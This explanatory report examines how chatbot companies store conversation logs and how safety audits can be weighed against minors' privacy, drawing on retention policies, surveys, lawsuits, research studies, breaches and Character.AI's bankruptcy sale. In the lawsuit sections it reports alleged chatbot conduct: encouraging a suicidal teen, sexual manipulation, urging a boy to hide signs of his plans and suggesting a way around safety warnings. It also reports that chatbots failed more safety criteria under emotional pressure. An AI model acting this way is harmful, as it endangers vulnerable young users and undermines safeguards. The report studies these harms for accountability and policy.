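# Keeping chatbot conversations for safety audits while protecting the privacy of minors

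## What is in a chat log, and what is special about a child's?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The companies that run them keep logs of most conversations. A conversation log contains the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, along with metadata such as the time, the account and the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). The log can show whether a chatbot harmed someone. If the user is a minor (under 18), it may also contain things the minor has told nobody else.

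Suppose a mother notices that her 14-year-old son has stopped eating lunch, and he mentions that ChatGPT has been helping him plan his meals. She wants to know what it told him. They can open the conversation together if he hasn't deleted it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, support staff cannot restore it, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Six weeks later, there may be no record of whether the chatbot gave him dangerous advice or urged him to see a doctor. Deletion also protects the boy, however, because his remarks about his body are no longer on the company's servers.

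### What companies store

A chat log can hold more than the typed text. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists prompts, uploaded files, photos, videos, shared screens, and recordings and transcripts of spoken conversations. Google also collects device identifiers, crash reports, the user's general location and, from its phone apps, data such as contacts and call logs. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) covers a similar range, including the user's date of birth, IP address, type of device and times of access.

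Companies also store data they derive from conversations, such as summaries, estimates of the user's age and scores for how risky a conversation looks. Google includes chat summaries and "personalized insights" in its list, and OpenAI estimates users' ages to give them an age-appropriate service. Derived data can be more explicit than the messages it is based on. For example, a user may be scored as a suicide risk, rightly or wrongly, on the basis of a hundred messages about sleep, school and friends that never mention self-harm.

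The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a bill Senator Edward Markey introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would count derived data as personal data whenever someone could reasonably link it to a person. The bill separates "input data", which the user provides, from "output", which the chatbot returns. The mother's question is about output, but a chatbot's reply such as "that amount should be fine" can't be understood without the question before it. Any record that can answer her will therefore also contain what her son disclosed.

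### The path of one message

When the boy sends a message, the first stored copy goes into his chat history, the list of conversations he sees on the screen. If he attaches a photo or a file, ChatGPT may save it separately, and OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not delete a file saved this way.

The message also passes through safety checks, in which a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, may flag the conversation as risky. Companies keep flagged conversations for a different length of time than ordinary ones, and people may read them. Google has human reviewers look at some chats to improve Gemini and find violations of its rules. If a user turns off the setting that saves chats to the account, Google still uses those chats, with reviewers' help, to protect against harm.

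Some copies of chats go to outside companies. OpenAI discloses personal data to vendors that provide hosting, customer support and safety services, among others. OpenAI promises in its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* to share the minimum content necessary and to hold vendors to confidentiality. Some of Google's reviewers work for outside contractors, and Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them out.

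Companies keep backups so that they can recover from a system failure. Google gives this as one reason for keeping temporary chats for three days, even though they never appear in the user's saved activity. OpenAI may keep backups of files that users save in business workspaces for up to 30 days after the files are deleted.

Finally, a company can use old conversations to train its next model. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if a user who has allowed training deletes a chat, Anthropic leaves it out of future training, but the data stay in training runs already under way and in finished models. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, complained in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that nobody outside the companies really knows what data they remove before training.

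The three companies publish these retention periods, the times after which they delete a stored record:

| Copy | Company | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Chat in the user's history | OpenAI | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Chat in the user's history | Google | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Temporary chat | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
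| Temporary chat | Google | 72 hours |
| Chat that a human reviewer has read | Google | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Chat flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic | Up to 2 years for the text, up to 7 years for the safety scores |
| Chat attached to a user's feedback | Anthropic | 5 years |
| De-identified copy for training | Anthropic | Up to 5 years, if the user allows training |

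Deleting a chat therefore removes the copy the user can see but leaves some other copies in place. All three companies also reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons. Clicking "thumbs down" on a bad answer from Claude can also extend how long the chat is kept, because Anthropic may then keep the related data for five years.

Even if a copy of the chat survives, it may not help the mother. Once Google has disconnected a reviewed chat from her son's account, he is protected from a curious contractor, but his conversation is also hard to find when she asks for it. Under Anthropic's retention periods, the company may instead hold a safety score between the second and seventh year for a conversation whose text is gone, so nobody can check whether the score was fair.

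### Privacy principles and the two kinds of review

Three principles in privacy law are meant to limit this accumulation. Data minimization requires a company to collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A chatbot that helps with algebra needs the equation but not the pupil's contact list. Purpose limitation bars the company from collecting data for one purpose and then using them for an unrelated one, such as targeting advertisements with a chat kept for a safety investigation. Storage limitation requires the company to delete the data, or remove whatever ties them to a person, once they are no longer needed for that purpose.

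All of these depend on the purpose, and "safety" is too vague to determine what a company should keep, because it covers at least two jobs that need different records.

An incident review reconstructs one harmful event. For the boy's case, a reviewer would need the whole conversation in order, with timestamps, the age on the account, the chatbot version, any flags, and what the company did about them. The record has to remain traceable to him and be kept until somebody complains, and a parent may take months to discover the problem.

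In a safety audit, the company or an outsider systematically checks whether safeguards work across many conversations. An auditor who wants to know how often a chatbot gives crash-diet advice to minors needs thousands of conversations and the users' approximate ages. The sample must include chats that no classifier flagged, because they include the ones the safeguard missed. The auditor rarely needs names and can often discard the text after counting the results.

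Confusing the two leads to bad storage rules. An anonymous sample is enough for an audit, so a company that keeps every user's full, named history "for audits" holds far more than it needs. But a company that keeps only the sample would have nothing to tell the mother. The U.S. Senate bill shows how easy the difference is to miss. It would forbid companies from processing a known minor's messages for almost any purpose other than answering during the current session, with exceptions for "testing and identifying risks of harm to users" and for addressing risks already identified. Audits fit the first exception, but it is less clear that either would let a company keep an ordinary-looking conversation for months in case a parent later asks about it.

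### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

Most Americans aged 9 to 17 have used an AI chatbot. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a survey of 1,204 people in this age group, conducted by the polling firm SSRS from March 18 to 26, 2026. It found that 67% had used chatbots. The share rose with age, from 58% of those aged 9 to 12 to 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17. *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center study (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar figure for teenagers. Of the 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 it surveyed in September and October 2025, 64% said they used chatbots. The study also found that 57% had used them to search for information and 54% to get help with schoolwork.

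A third survey gives a much higher number. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 90% of some 5,500 students had used an AI chatbot, according to the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the students were drawn between October 2025 and April 2026 from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the foundation, so the sample is large but does not represent the country.

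The surveys differ more on how many minors have personal conversations with chatbots, the conversations that matter most for privacy. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had gone to chatbots for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media found that 37% of the minors who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of everyone surveyed. NPR reported that in the Jed Foundation's data, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety.

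Much of this gap probably comes from the wording. "Emotional support" sounds serious, while "stressed" also covers the 15-year-old who told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT whether his grades would be okay after a chemistry test. The two national samples suggest that between an eighth and a third of minors bring their feelings to AI, and even an eighth would mean a great many logs.

Questions about health are even more common. Common Sense Media found that 57% of minors who use AI had asked it about their health or body. The share rose with age, from 42% of those aged 9 to 12 to 75% of those aged 16 and 17. These figures cover every kind of AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines, so some of the questions never entered a chatbot's log.

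### Why a minor's log is different

Adults also confide in chatbots, and their logs can embarrass or endanger them. But an adult can, in principle, read the terms and decide whether the service is worth the exposure. A ten-year-old can't judge how a stored sentence might affect them at 25. Common Sense Media asked minors whether chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI. While 71% correctly answered that this was true, only 24% were certain, and knowing it doesn't mean they understand the consequences. According to the findings that open the U.S. Senate bill, minors are also especially likely to mistake a chatbot for a real person and to disclose sensitive information to it.

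The usual legal remedy is to ask a parent. The US children's privacy rule requires companies to get parental consent before collecting data from a child under 13. *How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025), from EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, argues that chatbots are not exempt. OpenAI's European terms go further and require a parent's permission for every user under 18. But parents can't supervise chatbot use they don't know about, and McClain and colleagues found that only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

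The minors who confide in chatbots also tend to be those whom exposure could harm most. Kayla Anderson, who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that young people who use AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Her data cannot show whether chatbots make things worse or whether troubled students seek them out. Either way, the stored conversations that safety reviewers most need to see are likely to be the ones minors most want to keep private.

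Such a record could also cause harm over more years. A retention period that seems short for an adult can span most of adolescence. If a reviewer at Google reads a 15-year-old's conversation, the company may keep it until the child is 18. Someone who wrote about an eating disorder at 13 may have recovered and forgotten the conversation by the time they apply to a university, look for work or buy insurance.

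Parents have rights over a child's data, but their interests are not always the child's. Common Sense Media found that 17% of the minors who use chatbots had seen something from one that they felt "wasn't OK" or wasn't meant for their age. Only 33% of that group told a trusted adult about the most recent occasion, and 53% did not. The group had only about 140 respondents, so its percentages are rough. If most minors keep quiet, the log may be the only way for an adult to learn what happened, but it also records something the minor chose not to tell.

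Any special rule for children's logs is hard to apply because companies often do not know which logs are children's. NPR gives 13 as the minimum age on most popular chatbots, and OpenAI does not knowingly collect data from anyone younger. Yet more than half of children aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot, and Common Sense Media points out that ChatGPT works without an account. Many children's conversations must therefore be stored as an adult's or without a link to any particular person. To find them, a company has to use some form of age assurance, meaning any method of finding out or estimating a user's age, which adds another piece of personal data to the file of every user it checks, including adults.

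## What can reviewers learn from real conversations?

Two lawsuits over the deaths of teenage boys show what a family can learn from a conversation log, and how much that depends on who holds the log. Sewell Setzer III used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and Adam Raine used ChatGPT. Each boy's parents reviewed the conversations through their lawyers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

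Sewell, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google.

Garcia's first account of her son Sewell's last conversation, in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024), relied on a police report rather than information from the company. According to the report, Sewell logged on just before he died and told a character he was coming home to her, which the character encouraged. The complaint also cites his journal, in which he had written that he could not go a single day without the character.

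Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a U.S. Senate subcommittee that her lawyers in the lawsuit had reviewed other statements Sewell made in his last minutes. They could cite those statements in court, but more than 18 months after his death she had still not been allowed to read them, because the company claimed them as confidential "trade secrets".

Garcia argues that the messages show sexual grooming and manipulation. She also told the senators that the chatbot never told Sewell it was not human when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that the app had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult. If she is right, nobody would have acted even if a classifier had flagged the conversation.

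Garcia says the company argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The case ended in a settlement and dismissal in October 2026, according to Jones's *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), so no court has decided whether the conversations contributed to Sewell's death. Jones adds that nobody outside the company, which is now bankrupt, knows whether his chats are still in its training data.

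### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, had thought of ChatGPT as a homework helper until they searched his devices after his death and found his conversations. In *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden forever. Unlike Garcia, the Raines had their own copy of the chats, but only because the chats were still available when they searched.

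The copy covers about seven months. In September 2024 Adam was asking about geometry and chemistry, and a reviewer who saw only that first month would find ordinary help with schoolwork. By late fall he was describing loneliness and anxiety, and later he discussed suicide. His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and drew him away from his family. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would see it and try to stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

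The Raines also allege that OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores messages and images for risks such as self-harm, flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. Yet the last photograph Adam uploaded, which was directly related to his plans, scored 0%, and his parents say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

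The source of these numbers is unclear. In their complaint, the Raines say OpenAI's systems recorded them at the time. But in *Questions for the Record*, Matthew Raine (2025) wrote to the Senate only that "we believe" the systems were flagging Adam's chats. He also wrote that another number from the same part of the complaint, ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide, came from the family's own analysis. OpenAI offers its classifier to outsiders as the Moderation API, so someone with a transcript could have calculated the scores later. OpenAI did not address the figures in its public statement on the case.

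If the software raised 377 flags while Adam was alive, OpenAI had repeated warnings and did not act on them. If the lawyers computed the scores after his death, the scores show only that the classifier could have detected the danger. The transcript on Adam's devices can't show which happened, but OpenAI's derived data could if the company kept the flags and the times its software created them.

OpenAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same conversations. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI argued in court that a full reading shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam told it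 he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also points to messages in which Adam said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

Both sides' counts may be correct. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and undermine that advice in the messages in between. Matthew Raine wrote that ChatGPT suggested a way around its safety warnings, and that the warnings eventually stopped appearing. To check this, a reviewer needs to read the messages in sequence, because a total doesn't show what followed each referral. A reviewer with the complete log can establish that ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer, but not whether Adam would have lived without it.

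The Raines use the timestamps to connect their son's conversations to a decision at OpenAI. They allege that on February 12, 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their claim, but Adam's condition could also have been worsening for other reasons. One person's log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a safety audit might be able to by comparing many users before and after the change.

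OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, citing their sensitivity. By December 17, 2025, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision. In Garcia's case, the company's claim of secrecy kept her from seeing her son's words, while here the parents wanted the public to see more than OpenAI had proposed.

The Raine case is still open, so each side's reading of Adam's chats is still an allegation. In February 2026, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability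 cases* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco on December 1, 2026.

### Conversations that teenagers donate

Lawsuits reveal the conversations that ended worst. To see more ordinary ones, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, asked young people to share their own. They recruited families through high schools and online, and got the parents' consent and then the teenagers' agreement. In a video call with each participant, a researcher explained how to export chat histories from services such as ChatGPT, Character.AI and Snapchat's AI. Participants chose which parts to share and received a $15 gift card.

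Fifteen people, 11 aged 13 to 17 and four aged 18 to 21, gave the researchers 344 conversations. Software removed identifying details, and the researchers then checked the text by hand for anything it had missed. They split the conversations into 3,999 snippets, each a message and its reply, and labeled every snippet with the risks they saw in it. Three researchers first labeled the same 15% of the snippets independently to test whether they agreed on what was risky. Their agreement score was 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

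They judged 918 snippets unsafe, or about 23%. We can't use this figure to estimate how often chatbots endanger teenagers, because the sample is tiny, every teenager in it had a parent who agreed to the study, and participants could leave out whatever embarrassed them. The "unsafe" label also covers snippets that vary widely in severity, from sexual content to relationship advice from a chatbot.

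The more useful result is the seven risks the researchers had not expected. They started with a list of 84 risks from earlier work and added these seven because they kept turning up in the chats. In some chats, the chatbot introduced an unprompted sexual undertone or encouraged the user to violate someone's boundaries. In others, the young person relied on the chatbot to interpret a relationship. Many of these exchanges contain no alarming word for a simple filter to catch.

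Yu and colleagues then tested whether existing classifiers could detect the risks on their list. They used 12,449 snippets, about two-thirds of them synthetic. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a classifier misses unsafe text or flags safe text. OpenAI's Moderation API scored 0.09, and Aegis, the best of the existing tools, scored 0.73. A classifier the researchers trained on their own data scored 0.88.

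The comparison favors the researchers' classifier because the other tools were built to detect different things. A program designed to catch self-harm and violence will do badly on relationship advice. But the low scores also mean that a company that kept only the conversations those tools flagged could lose many of the exchanges the researchers considered unsafe.

Asking users to donate their chats protects privacy better than taking the chats from a company's servers without permission, but it probably misses the minors at greatest risk. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* that requiring parental consent tends to exclude these minors, and that children withhold sensitive information when nobody can guarantee confidentiality. A teenager whose parent is the source of the problem is unlikely to ask that parent for permission to take part.

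### Conversations with simulated teenagers

Twenty-five of the 91 risks on the expanded YouthSafe list never appeared in the donated chats. Yu and colleagues filled these gaps by having a language model write conversations between an invented young person and a chatbot. Other researchers use no real logs.

The largest of these studies is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, covering dangers such as suicide risk and abuse, requests for medical advice, and emotional attachment to the chatbot. The researchers turned these into 983 variants. A language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges, and another model graded the chatbot against 22 safety criteria.

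The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots through APIs, which let other software use a model. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria overall. When the researchers added an instruction that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence, the failure rate fell to 24.9%.

Telling the chatbots that they were talking to a minor improved their responses, but very unevenly. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%. But the instruction does little good if a chatbot doesn't recognize the danger. When the teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond properly 52% of the time with or without the instruction, and for self-harm the failure rate stayed close to 75%.

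Mock and colleagues also tested how chatbots respond when a teenager keeps asking after being refused. They ran a conversation until the chatbot refused a request or set a limit, then made copies and continued each with different replies. In one copy the teenager accepted the limit, and in another the teenager used emotional pressure to keep asking. Without the added instruction, pushing back raised failure rates on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80% of the chatbots got worse. When the teenager declined outside help, more than 90% of the chatbots had more failures involving emotional dependence.

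Real logs could not have isolated this effect as cleanly. Teenagers who argue with a chatbot may be more distressed than those who give up, or may be asking for something more dangerous, and either difference could also affect the chatbot's replies. In the simulation, the conversations are identical up to the teenager's reply.

The main weakness of this method is that the simulated teenager may not behave like a real one. In 7 of 12 assessments, clinicians rated the language model that the researchers chose "very realistic", which is encouraging but based on very few ratings. Because the researchers used APIs, the results also do not cover every safeguard in a company's own app, such as the safety notifications that OpenAI sends to parents. Companies use the technique too. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about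 mental health.

Automated grading needs a definition of a safe answer. To learn what that definition should be, Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who work with vulnerable young people, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. Each practitioner read two or three invented messages from a child in trouble, with two real chatbot replies to each, and judged whether the replies would leave the child better or worse off. The study's 12 messages covered subjects such as abuse, bullying and eating disorders.

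The practitioners found replies that looked acceptable but could do harm. Many existing tests count a refusal as a success, but a child who was already reluctant to seek help may take it as another rejection. The practitioners preferred replies that asked about the situation, made the risks clear and guided the child toward a trusted person, though they sometimes disagreed about what good support looks like. Each scenario consisted of a single message and reply, so the study could not capture a slow change like the one in Adam's log. The practitioners' predictions of how a child would react may also be wrong.

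### Which questions need real records

Simulation is the better method when a company knows what it wants to test. Before releasing a chatbot, engineers can check whether it gives crash-diet advice to a simulated 14-year-old. They can repeat the check after every update, without exposing a child to the advice or storing a child's messages.

Reviewers can learn some of the same things from test accounts, in which an adult uses the app while posing as an ordinary user. Garcia's side ran about two hours of such tests for her complaint. The tester created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual, but after a few exchanges the character "kissed" the tester. This is good evidence that the app could fail to follow its instructions, but Garcia can't learn from it what a character wrote to Sewell.

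An incident review needs the child's own log. Suppose the mother who wants to know what ChatGPT told her son about his meals opens a new account and types in the questions she thinks he asked. She may get different answers because the company may have replaced the model, and even the same model can answer the same question differently on another day. ChatGPT may also have used details it had stored about him, which a new account would lack. The Raines allege that its memory feature, which was on by default, stored personal details about Adam and used them to shape its replies.

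An auditor also needs real conversations to find out how common a harm is. The 43.3% failure rate in SAFE-Teen comes from scenarios that clinicians wrote to be risky, and the 23% in YouthSafe comes from 15 volunteers. Neither figure measures how many of the 14-year-olds who ask a chatbot about food get a dangerous answer. Measuring that requires a random sample of the service's real conversations.

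Real conversations can also contain harms that nobody thought to test for. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED that the words "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", an ancient Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that a person of his character was bound to suffer. His reading of the chats does not prove that they caused the death. But a tester would be unlikely to think of this scenario, and a classifier that looks for talk of self-harm would be unlikely to flag a discussion of Greek ethics.

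Once reviewers have found such a pattern, they can write a test for it and may need far fewer real conversations to keep checking for it. Mock and colleagues drew on YouthSafe when they wrote their safety criteria, so the chats that 15 young people donated helped shape a test of 18 chatbots.

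## What harm can come from keeping children's conversations?

Stored conversations can hurt a child in several ways. Outsiders may get hold of them, employees may read them, and the company may reuse them to train models or target advertisements. Children who think someone is watching may also stop asking for help. If a chatbot company fails, it may sell its users' conversations along with its other assets.

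### Breaches and unprotected databases

Stored conversations can be exposed, as happened at Bondu, a company that makes a stuffed dinosaur that talks with children using AI. *An AI Toy Exposed 50,000 Logs of Its Chats With Kids to Anyone With a Gmail Account* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that in January 2026 two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, logged in to Bondu's web portal with an ordinary Google account and could read almost every conversation children had had with the toy. Bondu confirmed that more than 50,000 transcripts were accessible. The portal also showed children's names, birth dates, family members' names and summaries of their chats.

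Bondu had built the portal so that parents could follow their children's conversations and staff could monitor the toy, but anyone with a Google account could log in and read the transcripts. The main exceptions were those that parents or staff had already deleted. Bondu took the portal down within minutes of hearing from the researchers, and its chief executive said the company had found no sign that anyone else had looked.

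In February 2026 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal said their staff had found thousands of audio replies from Miko, an AI robot for children, in a database that anyone could open. Some replies contained children's names. The company denied that user data had leaked. The senators' finding covers only the robot's side of the conversation, but a reply like "I'm sorry your brother hit you, Emma" would reveal most of what the child had said.

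General chatbot apps hold many more conversations. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in early 2026 that a researcher had gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI. The app's developer had misconfigured Firebase, a Google service that many phone apps use to store data. Some of the messages were questions about suicide. The app was not designed for children, and nobody has published a count of the minors affected. But most American teenagers use chatbots, so some of the messages were probably from minors.

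None of these cases required a sophisticated attack, which is good evidence that ordinary mistakes can expose children's chats. There is much less evidence that anyone has used a child's exposed chat against the child. In all three cases, the only known readers were the people who found the problem, though a company with poor security may also have poor records of who got in.

Stolen conversations could be used to blackmail children. A hacker stole patients' notes from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, and in 2020 began threatening to publish what individual patients had told their therapists unless they paid. The theft affected tens of thousands of people, and a Finnish court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the crimes in 2024. A teenager's chats with a "therapist" character could give a blackmailer similar material, in the teenager's own words.

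### Reading by staff and contractors

In 2025, contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's AI told Business Insider that they had seen users' names, phone numbers and photos alongside intimate personal details. Disconnecting a chat from its account, as Google does, doesn't do much to hide who the user is if they have typed their own name.

Employees have misused this kind of access at other companies. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Ring, Amazon's home camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos. The FTC said one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle.

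The Ring case is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because it concerned videos, mostly of adults. It does show that some employees will look at private material if nothing stops them. A teenager may also feel harmed when a reviewer reads their confession for a legitimate reason, but this harm is hard to measure, especially if the company never tells the teenager that someone read it.

### Training and advertising

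According to Jones, Character.AI states in its training documentation that it trains its models on users' interactions and that this data may contain personal information. Kentucky's attorney general has sued the company over this practice, alleging that it failed to get parental consent for children under 13, then used minors' emotional disclosures to improve its model while hiding that it was doing so. The state also accuses the company of "retroactively repurposing" user data, according to *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, a summary of the complaint by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. If that is true, the company turned some users' messages into training material after they had written them for another purpose.

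Advertisers could also use what a child tells a chatbot. Meta announced in October 2025 that in December it would start using people's conversations with its AI to choose ads in most countries, excluding sensitive subjects such as health. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT but said it would not show them to users it believed were under 18.

These promises depend on the company that makes them. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America warned the court in Character.AI's bankruptcy that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. For example, a company selling weight-loss products could learn from a few messages that the boy who asked ChatGPT about his meals was unhappy with his body and had stopped eating lunch. This harm is plausible, but it is only predicted. There is much stronger evidence that companies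 reuse chats than that reuse has injured a particular child.

### Why deleting a chat does not change a trained model

A language model is trained to predict each next word in a passage. Software measures how far off the predictions were and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If a child's chat is used in training, it affects those adjustments. The weights don't change if the company later deletes the chat from its database.

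Engineers can't just subtract the chat's contribution. Each adjustment during training depends on the model's weights at that moment, so the chat slightly changes the effect of every passage that follows. The surest way to remove its influence is to train a new model without the chat, which can be very expensive. Researchers have developed cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that try to make an existing model behave as if it had never seen certain data, but it is difficult to prove that such a method has removed every trace.

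One chat will usually influence a model too little for anyone to notice. The greater danger is that the model memorizes a passage and can repeat it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated a large amount of text with the model, picked out 1,800 passages it seemed likely to have memorized, and confirmed that 604 of them came from its training data. The recovered text included names, phone numbers, email addresses and conversations from an online chat service, some of which appeared in only one training document.

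GPT-2 learned from public web pages, and companies can reduce memorization by removing duplicates and personal details before training. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Character.AI's models can reproduce a child's chats, but it does show that information may remain in a model after the source file is deleted. Jones points out that European data protection authorities have given a similar warning about recovering personal data from models.

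Some of a model's skill may come from minors' conversations even if it can't repeat a sentence from them. If a company used thousands of lonely teenagers' chats to learn which replies kept them talking, it could delete every chat and still benefit from what it learned.

### Children who stop asking for help

Storing conversations could also harm children who avoid talking to a chatbot because they fear that someone will read what they write. Cha and colleagues raised the same concern about research with children, but most of the direct evidence comes from medicine.

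*Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (Ford, Millstein and colleagues, 1997) describes an experiment in which 562 high school students in California listened to a recording of a doctor's visit. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in a third. The students then said what they would do as that doctor's patient.

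Among students who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, either complete or with exceptions, 47% were willing to talk about sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises had a larger effect on whether students said they would return, with 67% saying so after a promise and 53% without one. The figure was 72% for complete confidentiality and still 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions.

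The experiment suggests that promising privacy makes some teenagers more willing to seek help, and that being honest about its limits removes only part of that benefit. The researchers assigned the recordings at random, so the promises probably caused the differences. But the students were reacting to an imaginary visit, and they may behave differently when they are actually in trouble.

The prospect of their parents being told may deter more teenagers. *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. If the clinics had to tell parents that they were seeking prescription contraceptives, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections. This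 survey, too, measured intentions rather than behavior.

Neither study involved a chatbot, so their findings may overstate or understate the harm of keeping chatbot conversations. A teenager who distrusts a chatbot may turn to a friend or a school counselor, which could be better for them, or may tell nobody. Storage alone may also deter few minors. In Common Sense Media's survey, most knew that chatbots might learn from what people tell them, and many discussed their feelings with AI anyway. They may worry less about an anonymous employee in another state reading their conversations than about their parents reading them.

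If monitoring does drive minors away, it also makes the logs less useful for safety audits. An auditor would see fewer conversations about suicide or abuse and might conclude that these problems had become rarer.

### Character.AI puts its users' chats up for sale

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells its assets. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reported that the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed high legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable, and potential investors' worries about lawsuits. Adams also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company. The app still had about 12 million monthly users, who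 spent about two hours a day on it.

The company split its assets between two deals. Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, without the chats. The other buyer would get most of the rest, including the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' data.

The second deal covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Some of the chats were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and in others AI characters had drawn children into sexual conversations. Each chat was linked to the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data. The sale also included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged.

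Risk scores help a safety reviewer check whether the company noticed that a child was in danger. They would also let a malicious buyer find the most vulnerable people without reading millions of chats. Users can't easily correct or delete scores they have never seen.

The number of minors is probably too low. It counts only US accounts whose users said they were under 18 (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*), so minors who gave a false age are among the other 19 million accounts.

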